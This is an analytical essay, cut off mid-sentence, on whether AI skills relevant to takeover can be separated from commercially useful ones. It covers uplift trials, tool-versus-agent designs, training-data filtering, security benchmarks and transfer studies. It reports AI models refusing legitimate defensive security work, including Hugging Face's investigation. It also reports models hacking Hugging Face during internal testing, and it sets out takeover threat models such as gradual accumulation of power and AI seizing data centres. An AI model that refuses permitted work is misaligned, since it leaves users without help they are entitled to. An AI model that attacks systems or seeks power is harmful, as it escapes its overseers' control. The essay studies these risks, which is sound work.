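Leading AI models already outperform experts on some written biology tests, so biology offers a way to measure the gap between knowing about a task and getting it done. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. All participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training, but nobody taught them how to do the work or told them which materials to use.

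Access to AI did not raise the number of people who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), against five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the internet group completed the step.

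The records suggest why access to AI didn't lead to more finished work. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI asked for materials sooner than the others, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. AI helped much more with written work. CSIS cites another study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a related laboratory procedure, compared with people using only the internet.

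The trial cannot rule out a sizeable benefit from AI. Only nine people completed the core tasks, far fewer than the researchers had expected when they set the sample size, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled results across all the tasks in an analysis they designed afterwards. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have either reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

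The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants were novices, who may not have noticed a model's mistakes or known what to ask next. An AI system that could pay trained technicians would avoid much of that difficulty. But the researchers supplied a working laboratory and never required participants to combine the tasks into one project, so a real attempt would face further obstacles.

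The trial is indirect evidence about takeover, since it measured people using AI, not AI systems pursuing a plan. More generally, it shows that practical results are hard to predict from test scores. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The researchers had also expected growing cells to be difficult, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Predictions about which skills can't be learned from text can be wrong in either direction.

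### Capability and power

Even a system with every skill on the lists would need some way to use them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this point central to their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats AI as a transformative technology comparable to electricity. They argue that the word "intelligence" conflates capability with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they use this distinction to reject the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous. They expect people and organisations to keep control, and more and more jobs to consist of directing AI systems.

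Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, considers a definition of intelligence that many people would accept, the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. By that definition, the most intelligent person in the world would be Donald Trump, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. They can achieve so much largely because other people carry out their orders, and someone with an identical mind but no office, money or followers could achieve very little.

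*What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk by Narayanan (2026), extends the point to the whole species. He argues that people today are superintelligent compared with someone from the ancient past because they have inherited more knowledge and better tools, though their brains are no better. Since AI is one of those tools, he argues, the relevant contest is between AI systems acting alone and humans assisted by AI. This is a good reason not to compare a future AI system with today's unaided humans. But the argument assumes that the humans' own AI systems would stay on their side, which is a question about propensity.

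Narayanan also argues that many limits on AI come from the world outside the lab. Developing a medical treatment often takes clinical trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, and faster thinking doesn't make patients respond sooner. No AI, however intelligent, could forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow too quickly. He concludes that an AI that can improve itself would not automatically become superintelligent.

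Some of these limits would protect humans more than others. Physical testing would slow an AI system trying to develop new technology. CSIS describes a 2026 project in which researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300 of them, and found 16 that worked. Even experts with specialised models needed the laboratory work. But a system trying to seize power could ignore the parts of medical testing that protect patients. If politics is as unpredictable as the weather, that would limit both humans and AI, so we can't conclude from it which would win.

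Reliability is another limit. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks might succeed every time on the same 70%, in which case a company can use it for those, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. Narayanan's team at Princeton University compared models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose greatly while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that fails unpredictably would be badly suited to a takeover, in which one mistake might expose the plan. However, businesses most often say that reliability is what they are missing, so AI companies have a strong reason to train for it, and this obstacle may shrink through ordinary product development.

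Another reason Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to arrive slowly is that organizations take time to adapt to new technology. Factory owners gained little at first when they replaced steam engines with electric generators. The large gains came about 40 years later, once they had rearranged factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe "a long causal chain" between better AI and its effects on society, and say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI.

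This is plausible as a forecast about the economy, but less reassuring about takeover. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, and they harmed another company without anyone having to reorganise around them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the broader objection that slow early effects would not show that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. The incident was still very far from a takeover. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales argues that the most radical ways for humans to lose power would require AI systems to gain extremely strong forms of power, and he considers the case for expecting them to do so speculative.

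### What a very large workforce could do

Karnofsky argues that AI could gain power because hundreds of millions of copies could do valuable work, such as scientific research, and acquire whatever else they needed. But commercially useful research is probably not the skill a takeover would require. Turning a discovery into a product requires building and revising physical designs, finding the components, passing safety tests and persuading people to buy it. The first developer might have six months to two years before a competitor had a similar AI system, and many discoveries would not pay off in that time.

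Mines, energy plants and drones would give more direct control over resources and territory than research would. Operating them takes knowledge of particular places and machines that an AI might not gain from research on a computer. The developer could shorten the delay between discovery and production by borrowing against its discoveries, since investors might pay for a promising design long before anyone had manufactured it. Factories would still take time to build, and competitors would be bidding for the same land, energy and raw materials.

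A workforce of that size would also be hard to organise. A thousand robots in a mine are fairly simple to put to work because they can all do similar jobs, but a thousand office workers need to do different things in the right order without undoing one another's work, and someone has to decide who does what. Being good at research doesn't guarantee being good at this. However, companies would have some years to learn with less capable systems, and they could use their best systems to supervise the others. Any business that runs many agents will want them to work together, so companies also have reason to train the skill of organising large groups of agents.

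A takeover might not depend on such large numbers. A smaller group of systems in the right positions could have more power than a hundred million copies doing research under close supervision.

### How AI systems come to have access

CSIS gives several examples of skill without the means to use it. An AI model can write propaganda but has no audience that trusts it, and it can explain uranium enrichment but has no centrifuges. These gaps are larger for a model that only answers questions in a chat window than for one working inside an organisation that already has an audience or a factory.

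Companies give AI systems access because access makes them more useful. An assistant that can read a calendar but not change it leaves the user to make the changes, and a purchasing agent that can't spend money can only recommend purchases. Together, these permissions could give a system much of what it would otherwise have to seize. This is the main weakness in treating power as a separate barrier, because the commercial pressure that improves skills also leads companies to grant more access. A company can be more cautious with permissions than with skills, though, since it can withdraw a permission without retraining the model.

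The gradual version of the takeover argument relies on this process. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes two ways superhuman systems might come to control the future. They might do so rapidly, through extremely powerful technology or strategy, or they might slowly accumulate power and resources because these are more available to them than to the average human. The slow route doesn't require a system to carry out any single operation without practice, so it also weakens Reed's objection. But it gives people much longer to notice and respond.

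Narayanan himself allows for such a transfer. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets him as accepting that AI could take over most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan says that a future in which AI systems own and run companies would already be dystopian, whether or not the systems shared human values. He thinks people can prevent it, but only through hard work in policy and politics. His case for continued human control is therefore partly a recommendation. It shows that humans could withhold power from capable systems, but offers much less evidence about whether they would if a competitor were gaining an advantage by granting it.

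Competition between countries would make withholding access even harder. Karnofsky's scenario requires a place where AI systems can run without humans being able to shut them down. If the United States and China each saw advanced AI as essential to their security, either might build protected sites for it, with independent power supplies and defences against attack. Officials would do this because they feared a rival, without any AI system having to trick or persuade them. The systems would still have to stop the people inside from switching them off, but much of the physical protection would already be in place.

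## The case that the dangerous skills can be left out

Some researchers accept that companies now train many of the skills a takeover would need, but deny that companies have to build AI this way. They think the overlap comes from a decision to sell general-purpose systems that plan and act on their own. A company could instead sell systems that each do one job or that only answer questions, or it could keep particular knowledge out of a general model. If customers would be nearly as happy with those products, then the dangerous skills have a simpler substitute, and the second premise of the overlap argument fails.

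### Separate services in place of one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that customers want AI for particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that none of these tasks needs every skill an AI system could have. He therefore expects advanced AI to take the form of many services. Sotala (2020) summarises a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translation system would count, even though it needs a detailed understanding of engineering, history and science, as long as it uses that knowledge only to translate.

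Drexler separates improving AI from using it in the world, and argues against the picture of a single agent that improves itself and then uses its new abilities. Some AI systems would do development work, such as designing, testing and upgrading services, and the services they produced would not modify themselves. The collection could do anything, because it could always add another service, but no single member would have all the skills.

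This arrangement gives developers controls they would lack over a single agent. They can limit the information each component receives, or restore a component to an earlier saved state so that it keeps nothing from its last job. They can also have independently built systems check one another's proposals for faults.

Drexler thinks customers who use bounded services would give up neither efficiency nor generality. That seems right for customers who can say in advance what they want, but less convincing for someone who wants an AI to run a business, or to make money by any legal means it can find, because deciding which tasks to do is most of that job. With bounded services, the owner would have to make those decisions or pay someone else to. Drexler describes money-maximising agents as a particularly difficult problem, so he does not deny that people might want them.

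Drexler also argued in 2019 that a unified agent would be harder to build than a set of services and would require conceptual breakthroughs. Language models have weakened this argument considerably. One model can now translate, write code and search the web, and developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools and instructions. Drexler expected ordinary engineering to keep the services separate, but companies would now have to choose to do so. He conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that good services would make such agents easier to build, and that people would probably build them unless actively prevented.

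### A system that predicts but does not act

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a more specific design, which they call Scientist AI. It has two parts. A world model looks at observations and produces theories about what caused them, each with a probability. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates how likely Y is by averaging over the theories. In simplified form,

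P(Y given X) = sum over all theories of P(Y given X and the theory) × P(theory).

Suppose the system gives one theory of a disease a probability of 0.7 and its only rival 0.3. If a drug would work with probability 0.9 under the first theory and 0.2 under the second, the drug's overall probability of working is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The system reports this number and does nothing else.

A language model trained on text learns what people write, which may be false. If "AI will never surpass humans" appears in the training text, that shows only that somebody wrote it. Scientist AI is supposed to treat a statement's truth as one possible reason someone wrote it, and to estimate separately how likely the statement is to be true.

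Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence, but its only action is to output a probability. Because each question has a single correct probability given the data, a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effects. It also keeps no memory between questions. Some predictions can make themselves come true, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. To avoid this, users could ask for the probability in an imagined world where the system does not exist. A real neural network would only approximate the correct answers, and much of the research plan deals with the resulting errors.

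Customers would lose every service that requires the AI to act. Scientist AI could estimate which of twenty experiments would be most informative, or how likely a repair is to fix a bug, but someone else would have to run the experiment or install the repair. That might not matter much to a research laboratory, but a company hoping to replace staff with agents would lose most of what it was paying for.

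Bengio and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting that Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. They say the guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent. Customers would then keep their agents, but the agents would still have the dangerous skills, so safety would depend on the guardrail.

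### Keeping autonomy, generality and intelligence apart

A third proposal does not depend on a particular design. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would let companies build systems that lack at least one of these, though he thinks systems with two would still need careful management. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A very knowledgeable system that only answers questions is general and intelligent but not autonomous, and a modest personal assistant is general and autonomous but not especially capable.

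Aguirre wants governments to enforce this mainly through liability. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even without proof of carelessness, and in some cases executives would face criminal charges. Developers who could show that a system was weak, narrow or passive would face only the ordinary rules. As a backstop, he proposes caps of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it.

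The caps would weaken over time. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI systems improved at that rate, developers could do with 10²⁷ operations after five years what took about 10²⁹ at the start, and regulators would have to lower the cap roughly a hundredfold to keep the same limit on capability.

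He believes people could get almost everything they want from AI under these rules, partly because some of the most useful systems are narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. But he admits medical progress would be slower if human researchers used AI tools instead of handing the research over to AI, which he calls "a real cost". Employers who want to automate whole jobs would lose more, because a job usually takes some independence, breadth and competence at once.

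Aguirre also warns in a footnote that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and intelligent system that nobody can easily make autonomous. If so, a company could comply by selling a passive system that already had nearly all the skills on the takeover lists.

### When people supply the planning

All three proposals withhold some planning or initiative from the AI, but people can supply both. A government agency or a criminal group could plan how to seize power and use bounded services to break into networks, write propaganda and design weapons. Its members would decide when to act, when to hide and how to respond to setbacks, so the AI would need great skill at each task but no goals or understanding of its own position. Drexler lists help for bad actors among the risks of his model, and Bengio and colleagues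 say that someone could use Scientist AI to design bioweapons or plan the manipulation of an election.

If such a group succeeded, people would hold the power, so this would not be an AI takeover. The attempt would also be easier to detect in some ways, because the members would have to communicate and move money. They could also direct only so many systems at once. This possibility is a strong reason to worry about capable tools, but it does not show that these designs would fail to stop AI systems from taking control themselves.

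A more direct problem is that people could turn the tool into an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user might do this with Scientist AI. The user writes a program that repeatedly queries the model about what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and adds the result to the next query. The program supplies the memory and persistence that the designers left out, and the model needs no further training. A language model trained only to predict text can be used in much the same way if the user states a goal in the text and treats the model's continuation as the next action.

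An agent assembled like this might be slow or clumsy, but it would improve as the predictions improved. Companies would have an obvious reason to build one, because it would restore the automation they had lost. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a second copy of Scientist AI to screen questions and answers for danger, but say that technical measures would not be enough without laws and treaties. The proposals would therefore work best if nearly everyone with access to a powerful system followed the same rules.

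### Taking knowledge out of a general model

A company could keep selling general agents but try to make them ignorant of particular subjects. At first, researchers mostly attempted this by "unlearning", adjusting a trained model so that it no longer gives useful answers about a hazardous topic. WMDP, a 2024 benchmark, became a standard way to test the results. Its biology questions cover knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons.

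*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently undo existing unlearning methods. This is probably because unlearning hides the knowledge without removing it. The problem matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

O'Brien and colleagues tried removing the text before training instead. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their stronger filter discarded any document that contained at least two listed terms associated with hazardous biology. It removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a second program judged whether the documents flagged in the final stage were actually about the hazardous topics, which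 reduced the share removed from that stage to 4.96%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

A model that knows no biology can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by choosing the longest of the four answers, while random guessing would give 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also had the models rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and the researchers found no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

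The filtered models' scores on the removed topics also stayed low after O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about those topics. This was more than ten times as much retraining as the unlearning methods had withstood. A leading unlearning method failed quickly even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. But each retraining run took only about 17 hours on two chips. A well-funded group, or an AI system that had gained control of a data centre, could retrain a model for much longer.

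Some AI companies have said that they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. More recently, Rathi and Radford tested a finer filter in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Rathi works at Stanford and at Anthropic, one of these companies, and Radford is independent. They removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues had done, because models can learn from passing remarks. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of the English documents it was trained on.

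Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to show real dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while preserving biology. They filtered individual words or parts of words out of the training data. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging, but commercial models are far larger than any of these.

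A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it reads. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage containing the answer to a hazardous question, the models answered well. Adding an unlearning method prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the passage. They point out that someone who can give a model a search tool could usually find the information without the model, so the model adds little to the danger. This is more reassuring about human misuse than about takeover, where the AI system itself would do the searching.

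### Why programming may be harder to remove than pathogens

Dangerous skills may be unusually easy to leave out in biology. Which mutations appeared in a particular virus experiment is a fact, and a model that has never read about the experiment can't easily work it out. Documents about such experiments share a distinctive vocabulary, so a filter can find them. Few customers would miss these documents, and a company could give trusted virologists a separate database, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

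Programming is different because it is a skill, and companies want their models to be very good at it. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) shows how close ordinary programming can be to hacking. The benchmark turns each of 430 software flaws into three tasks. In the first, the model looks for a flaw in the code and explains it. In the second, it triggers the flaw to show that it is real. In the third, it writes a working exploit.

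One of their examples is a flaw in PHP, a language used to build websites, in which poor error handling can make a program write data outside the memory set aside for it. An analysis explains the mistake, a demonstration uses it to crash PHP, and an exploit uses it to give an attacker control of a remote server. Anyone repairing the flaw needs the analysis and would probably want the demonstration to test the repair. If a company removed every text explaining such errors from its training data, its model would make them in its own code. Anthropic has also said that its models' skills at patching and exploiting improved together.

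Filtering also happens too early to remove everything, because models get much of their programming practice later, in training environments. A model that had never read about a hacking technique might still discover it while trying to make programs work. O'Brien and colleagues, like Rathi and Radford, tested knowledge of biology and medicine, so we can't infer much from their results about whether a skill learned by practice would stay removed.

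A company could still limit its models' hacking skill without removing it, by leaving published exploits out of the training data and not building environments in which models break into computers. This would probably make the models slower and less reliable at hacking, but the size of the effect depends on how far good programmers can become good hackers without that practice.

Strategy and persuasion may be even harder to filter out than programming, because they appear in so much ordinary writing that a model trained without that writing would be a poor assistant. Of the skills on the takeover lists, filtering seems best suited to knowledge of particular weapons, which many routes to a takeover would not require.

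### Refusing to use a skill the model still has

In practice, companies mostly leave hacking skill in their models and try to control who uses it. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters that stop a conversation, and limit who can use the strongest versions. These measures can reduce misuse, but they don't change what the models can do.

Saebo and colleagues tested how well such controls separate safe requests from risky ones. Three security experts scored each demonstration task from 1 to 4 by how close a correct answer would bring someone to a usable attack. The researchers counted all the analysis tasks and the demonstrations scoring 1 or 2 as safe, and everything else as risky. This gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

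They then scored ten models by adding the share of safe requests the model accepted to the share of risky requests it refused, and subtracting 1. A perfect model would score 1, and one that refused everything would score 0. A crude rule of helping with analysis and refusing everything else would accept 430 of the 587 safe requests and refuse every risky one, for a score of 0.733. None of the ten models beat that rule, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724.

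Five of the seven models available only through their companies refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 refused the safer demonstrations more often than the riskier ones (93.0% against 75.8%). The three open-weight models almost never refused, and they produced working answers to 59% to 64% of the risky requests that the researchers could check. A user refused by one company could therefore get much of the same help from an open-weight model.

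People find it hard to separate safe from risky too. When Saebo and colleagues compared pairs of expert ratings for the same task, the two ratings matched exactly only 52.5% of the time and fell on the same side of the line between safe and risky 82.4% of the time. Still, the line seems to mark a real difference. When the researchers gave an open-weight DeepSeek model a demonstration with the highest score, it produced a working exploit in 26 of 27 cases, compared with 15 of 27 without one.

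For the seven closed models, 99.5% of the refusals came from the companies' filters or from the system switching to another model, rather than from the model's own decision. In 12 cases, a filter stopped Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra after the model had already left a working demonstration or exploit in its files. These cases are good evidence that the models still had the skill. A filter on customers' requests would do little to restrain a model that the company runs internally without that filter.

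Companies also remove some of these protections to measure a model's hacking skill. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* reports that both companies do this in testing. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during such testing, so limiting public access to a model would not have prevented the attack.

Refusals can also hinder defenders. After Hugging Face detected the intrusion, it tried to use Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models to investigate, but they refused. Hugging Face complained that the guardrails "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". Defenders often have to take an exploit apart to find out what the attacker did, and a filter that can't distinguish this from an attack blocks that work.

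Alex Stamos, of the software security company Corridor, said White House restrictions had made American models harder to use for defence. In June, the US government had made Anthropic suspend public access to Fable over its hacking skill. Anthropic restored access two weeks later with a new guardrail that it said would reject some harmless requests. Stamos also expected criminal and state-sponsored hackers to have comparable skills within months, because users can permanently remove the guardrails from open-weight models.

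Hugging Face finished its defensive work with a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A developer that left hacking skill out of its models altogether would give security teams the same reason to use another company's models, and those teams are among the customers most willing to pay for that skill.

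## Whether skill in one field carries over to another

A company can leave a dangerous skill out of its models only if the models don't pick it up from their other training. The overlap argument assumes that they do, at least for skills that have no training environment of their own. Most of the evidence comes from comparing existing models' scores on different tests. A smaller number of studies train a model on one kind of task and test it on another, which provides much better evidence of whether training in one skill improves another.

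### Measuring how close two skills are

Suppose a researcher wants to know how close programming is to hacking. Four measurements would help:

- Correlation across models: whether the models that do best on programming tests also do best on hacking tests.
- Time lag: how long after models reach a given level in programming they reach a comparable level in hacking.
- Transfer ratio: when a developer trains a model only on programming, how many points its hacking score rises for each point its programming score rises.
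- Catch-up training: how much practice at hacking a model that programs well still needs to reach a given level.

Researchers can calculate correlations and time lags from published scores alone, but neither can show that training in one skill improves the other, because companies might train the two skills separately and improve them at the same pace. A transfer ratio can show this if researchers compare copies of one model that differ only in their training. Measuring catch-up training requires a similar comparison. If a model trained on programming needs fewer hacking exercises to catch up than an otherwise identical model, the programming training must have helped.

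Measures of transfer can give conflicting results. For example, programming practice might raise a model's programming score by 20 points and its hacking score by only 2, a transfer ratio of 0.1, but also cut the number of exercises the model needs to learn hacking from 10,000 to 500. The low ratio would then be falsely reassuring, because anyone able to retrain the model could teach it hacking with relatively few exercises.

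### How a shared trend produces a correlation

Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so scores on two skills can rise together even if neither skill helps the other. An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that coding scores and hacking scores have a correlation of 0.90 across many models, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship. Coding scores have a correlation of 0.95 with release date, and hacking scores have one of 0.93. The partial correlation estimates how strongly coding and hacking go together among models released at the same time:

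r(coding and hacking, date fixed) = (r_CH − r_CD × r_HD) ÷ √[(1 − r_CD²) × (1 − r_HD²)]

Here C is coding, H is hacking and D is date. With the invented numbers,

(0.90 − 0.95 × 0.93) ÷ √[(1 − 0.95²) × (1 − 0.93²)] = 0.0165 ÷ 0.1148 ≈ 0.14.

So if two models came out in the same month, knowing which was the better programmer would barely help predict which was the better hacker.

Because every correlation is this high, small errors in them can change the adjusted figure a lot. If the correlation between coding and hacking were 0.92 instead of 0.90, the adjusted figure would be 0.32, and if it were 0.88, the adjusted figure would be slightly negative. Release date is also only a stand-in for whatever changed over time, such as the amount of computation, the quality of the data and the amount of coding practice. If every company added similar amounts of coding practice each year, and that practice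 made models better hackers, holding the date fixed would hide a real effect.

### One score for many benchmarks

The best-known evidence that AI skills rise together is the capability index published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The index gives each model one score, and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts how a model with that score will do on each benchmark. In its simplest form, the curve is

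expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (model's score − benchmark's difficulty))).

For example, if a benchmark had a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model scoring 130 would get about 27% of the answers right, one scoring 140 half, and one scoring 150 about 73%. Most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several, much as a teacher could compare two exams using students who sat both. Epoch set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

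The index's units have no natural meaning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, compares them to IQ points, whose spacing also depends on modelling assumptions. A rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as one from 140 to 150. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field, so the index could miss a system that was excellent at hacking and poor at everything else.

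Still, a single score fits the results surprisingly well. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. If skills in different fields were mostly separate, this gap should be much bigger.

Release dates probably account for some of this. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that correlations are higher when sparse results span a long period, because models built years apart differ on almost any task. It partly attributes some high correlations involving FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, to this effect. The same effect occurs in the invented example about coding and hacking.

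### What the single score leaves out

Another Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, looks at what remains after taking out the general factor. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variance among models as possible, then a second weighted sum that captures as much of the rest as possible, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so it works much like an average of all the benchmarks.

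The second component was borderline statistically significant, and the others looked like noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at office tasks, operating a computer and the factory-building game Factorio, but relatively bad at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so the component is called "Claudiness" in the analysis.

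Many of the scores were missing, and Epoch filled the gaps using results from similar models, which may have made the data look more uniform than they were. The half of the variance outside the first component isn't all noise, though little of it forms a clear pattern.

The general factor has two very different explanations, which would produce almost the same benchmark tables. In what Epoch calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and companies do all of that work because customers want all the abilities.

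Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Like Reed, Epoch thinks companies' heavy spending on specialised training environments may be stronger evidence.

The overlap argument depends heavily on whether skill in one field necessarily carries over to others. If it does, companies could not sell excellent AI programmers without also producing excellent AI strategists. If it doesn't, AI would still learn to hack wherever companies train it to, but its planning against human opponents could fall far behind, because such planning is so difficult to grade.

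### Time horizons in different fields

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete, called their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting levels. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and warns that its own tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

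Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* gives examples of how much AI's abilities can vary between tasks. At the time, the best systems scored only a little over 40% on a benchmark of simple computer tasks that take people about two minutes each. Yet systems of the same period could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

If horizons in two fields double at the same rate, the gap between them corresponds to a fixed delay:

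time lag = doubling time × log₂(longer horizon ÷ shorter horizon).

Suppose, for illustration, that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every six months in both programming and negotiation, and that models can manage eight-hour programming tasks but only fifteen-minute negotiations. That is a 32-fold gap, or five doublings, so negotiation is two and a half years behind. A thousandfold gap would mean a delay of about five years. Delays like these could give people time to anticipate a dangerous skill, if the trends continued.

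However, similar growth rates are weak evidence of transfer. Spending on AI has risen in all fields at once, and so has the computation available for training. Two skills could improve at the same rate for years because companies invest in both, then improve at different rates once they stop investing in one.

### Dangerous knowledge and general ability

An older study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), directly tested whether dangerous knowledge rises with general ability, though its main question was whether companies could present ordinary progress as progress in safety. It combined twelve general benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, then compared that score with results on other tests, including WMDP, which measures knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks.

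The rank correlations between dangerous knowledge and general ability were 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. (Ren and colleagues print them as negative because they count a model as safer when it gets these questions wrong.) The general benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so dangerous knowledge was no more separate from general ability than ordinary subjects were from each other.

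These models are very old, and WMDP's multiple-choice questions test knowledge rather than the ability to carry out tasks. Training compute predicted WMDP scores about as well as general ability did. Perhaps larger models scored higher just because they were trained on more text about every subject.

The filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues support that explanation for biology, since removing the relevant documents from the training data removed the knowledge without apparent harm to the models' knowledge of other subjects. So a very high correlation can disappear when the training data changes. The correlation reflected how companies had chosen to train their models, and did not show that the two kinds of knowledge were inseparable.

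More recently, *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models released over 41 months and also found that hazardous chemical and biological knowledge increased within every model family. It measured how well each model resisted attempts to get harmful help and how usable its harmful answers were. The correlations among these two measures and knowledge were only 0.33 to 0.56. Resistance partly reflects a model's inclinations rather than its abilities, but these correlations are another reason not to treat a knowledge test score as a measure of everything a model could do with that knowledge.

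### Training on mathematics and testing on other things

Controlled experiments avoid the problem of release dates by starting with one model and changing only its training. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields. The training method seemed to explain much of the difference, so they tested its effect on Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-weight model, using about 47,000 mathematics problems.

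One copy of a model learned mathematics by supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a larger model, and another learned it by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Both became much better at mathematics. On a programming benchmark, the reinforcement learning copy rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, while the fine-tuned copy fell to 21.9%. On a test of following instructions, the reinforcement learning copy stayed at about 70%, while the fine-tuned copy fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. This result favours the overlap argument, since companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

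The size of the effect is harder to judge. The reinforcement learning copy gained an average of 26 points on four mathematics benchmarks and 11 on programming, a transfer ratio of about 0.4. Huan and colleagues use a different measure, the Transferability Index:

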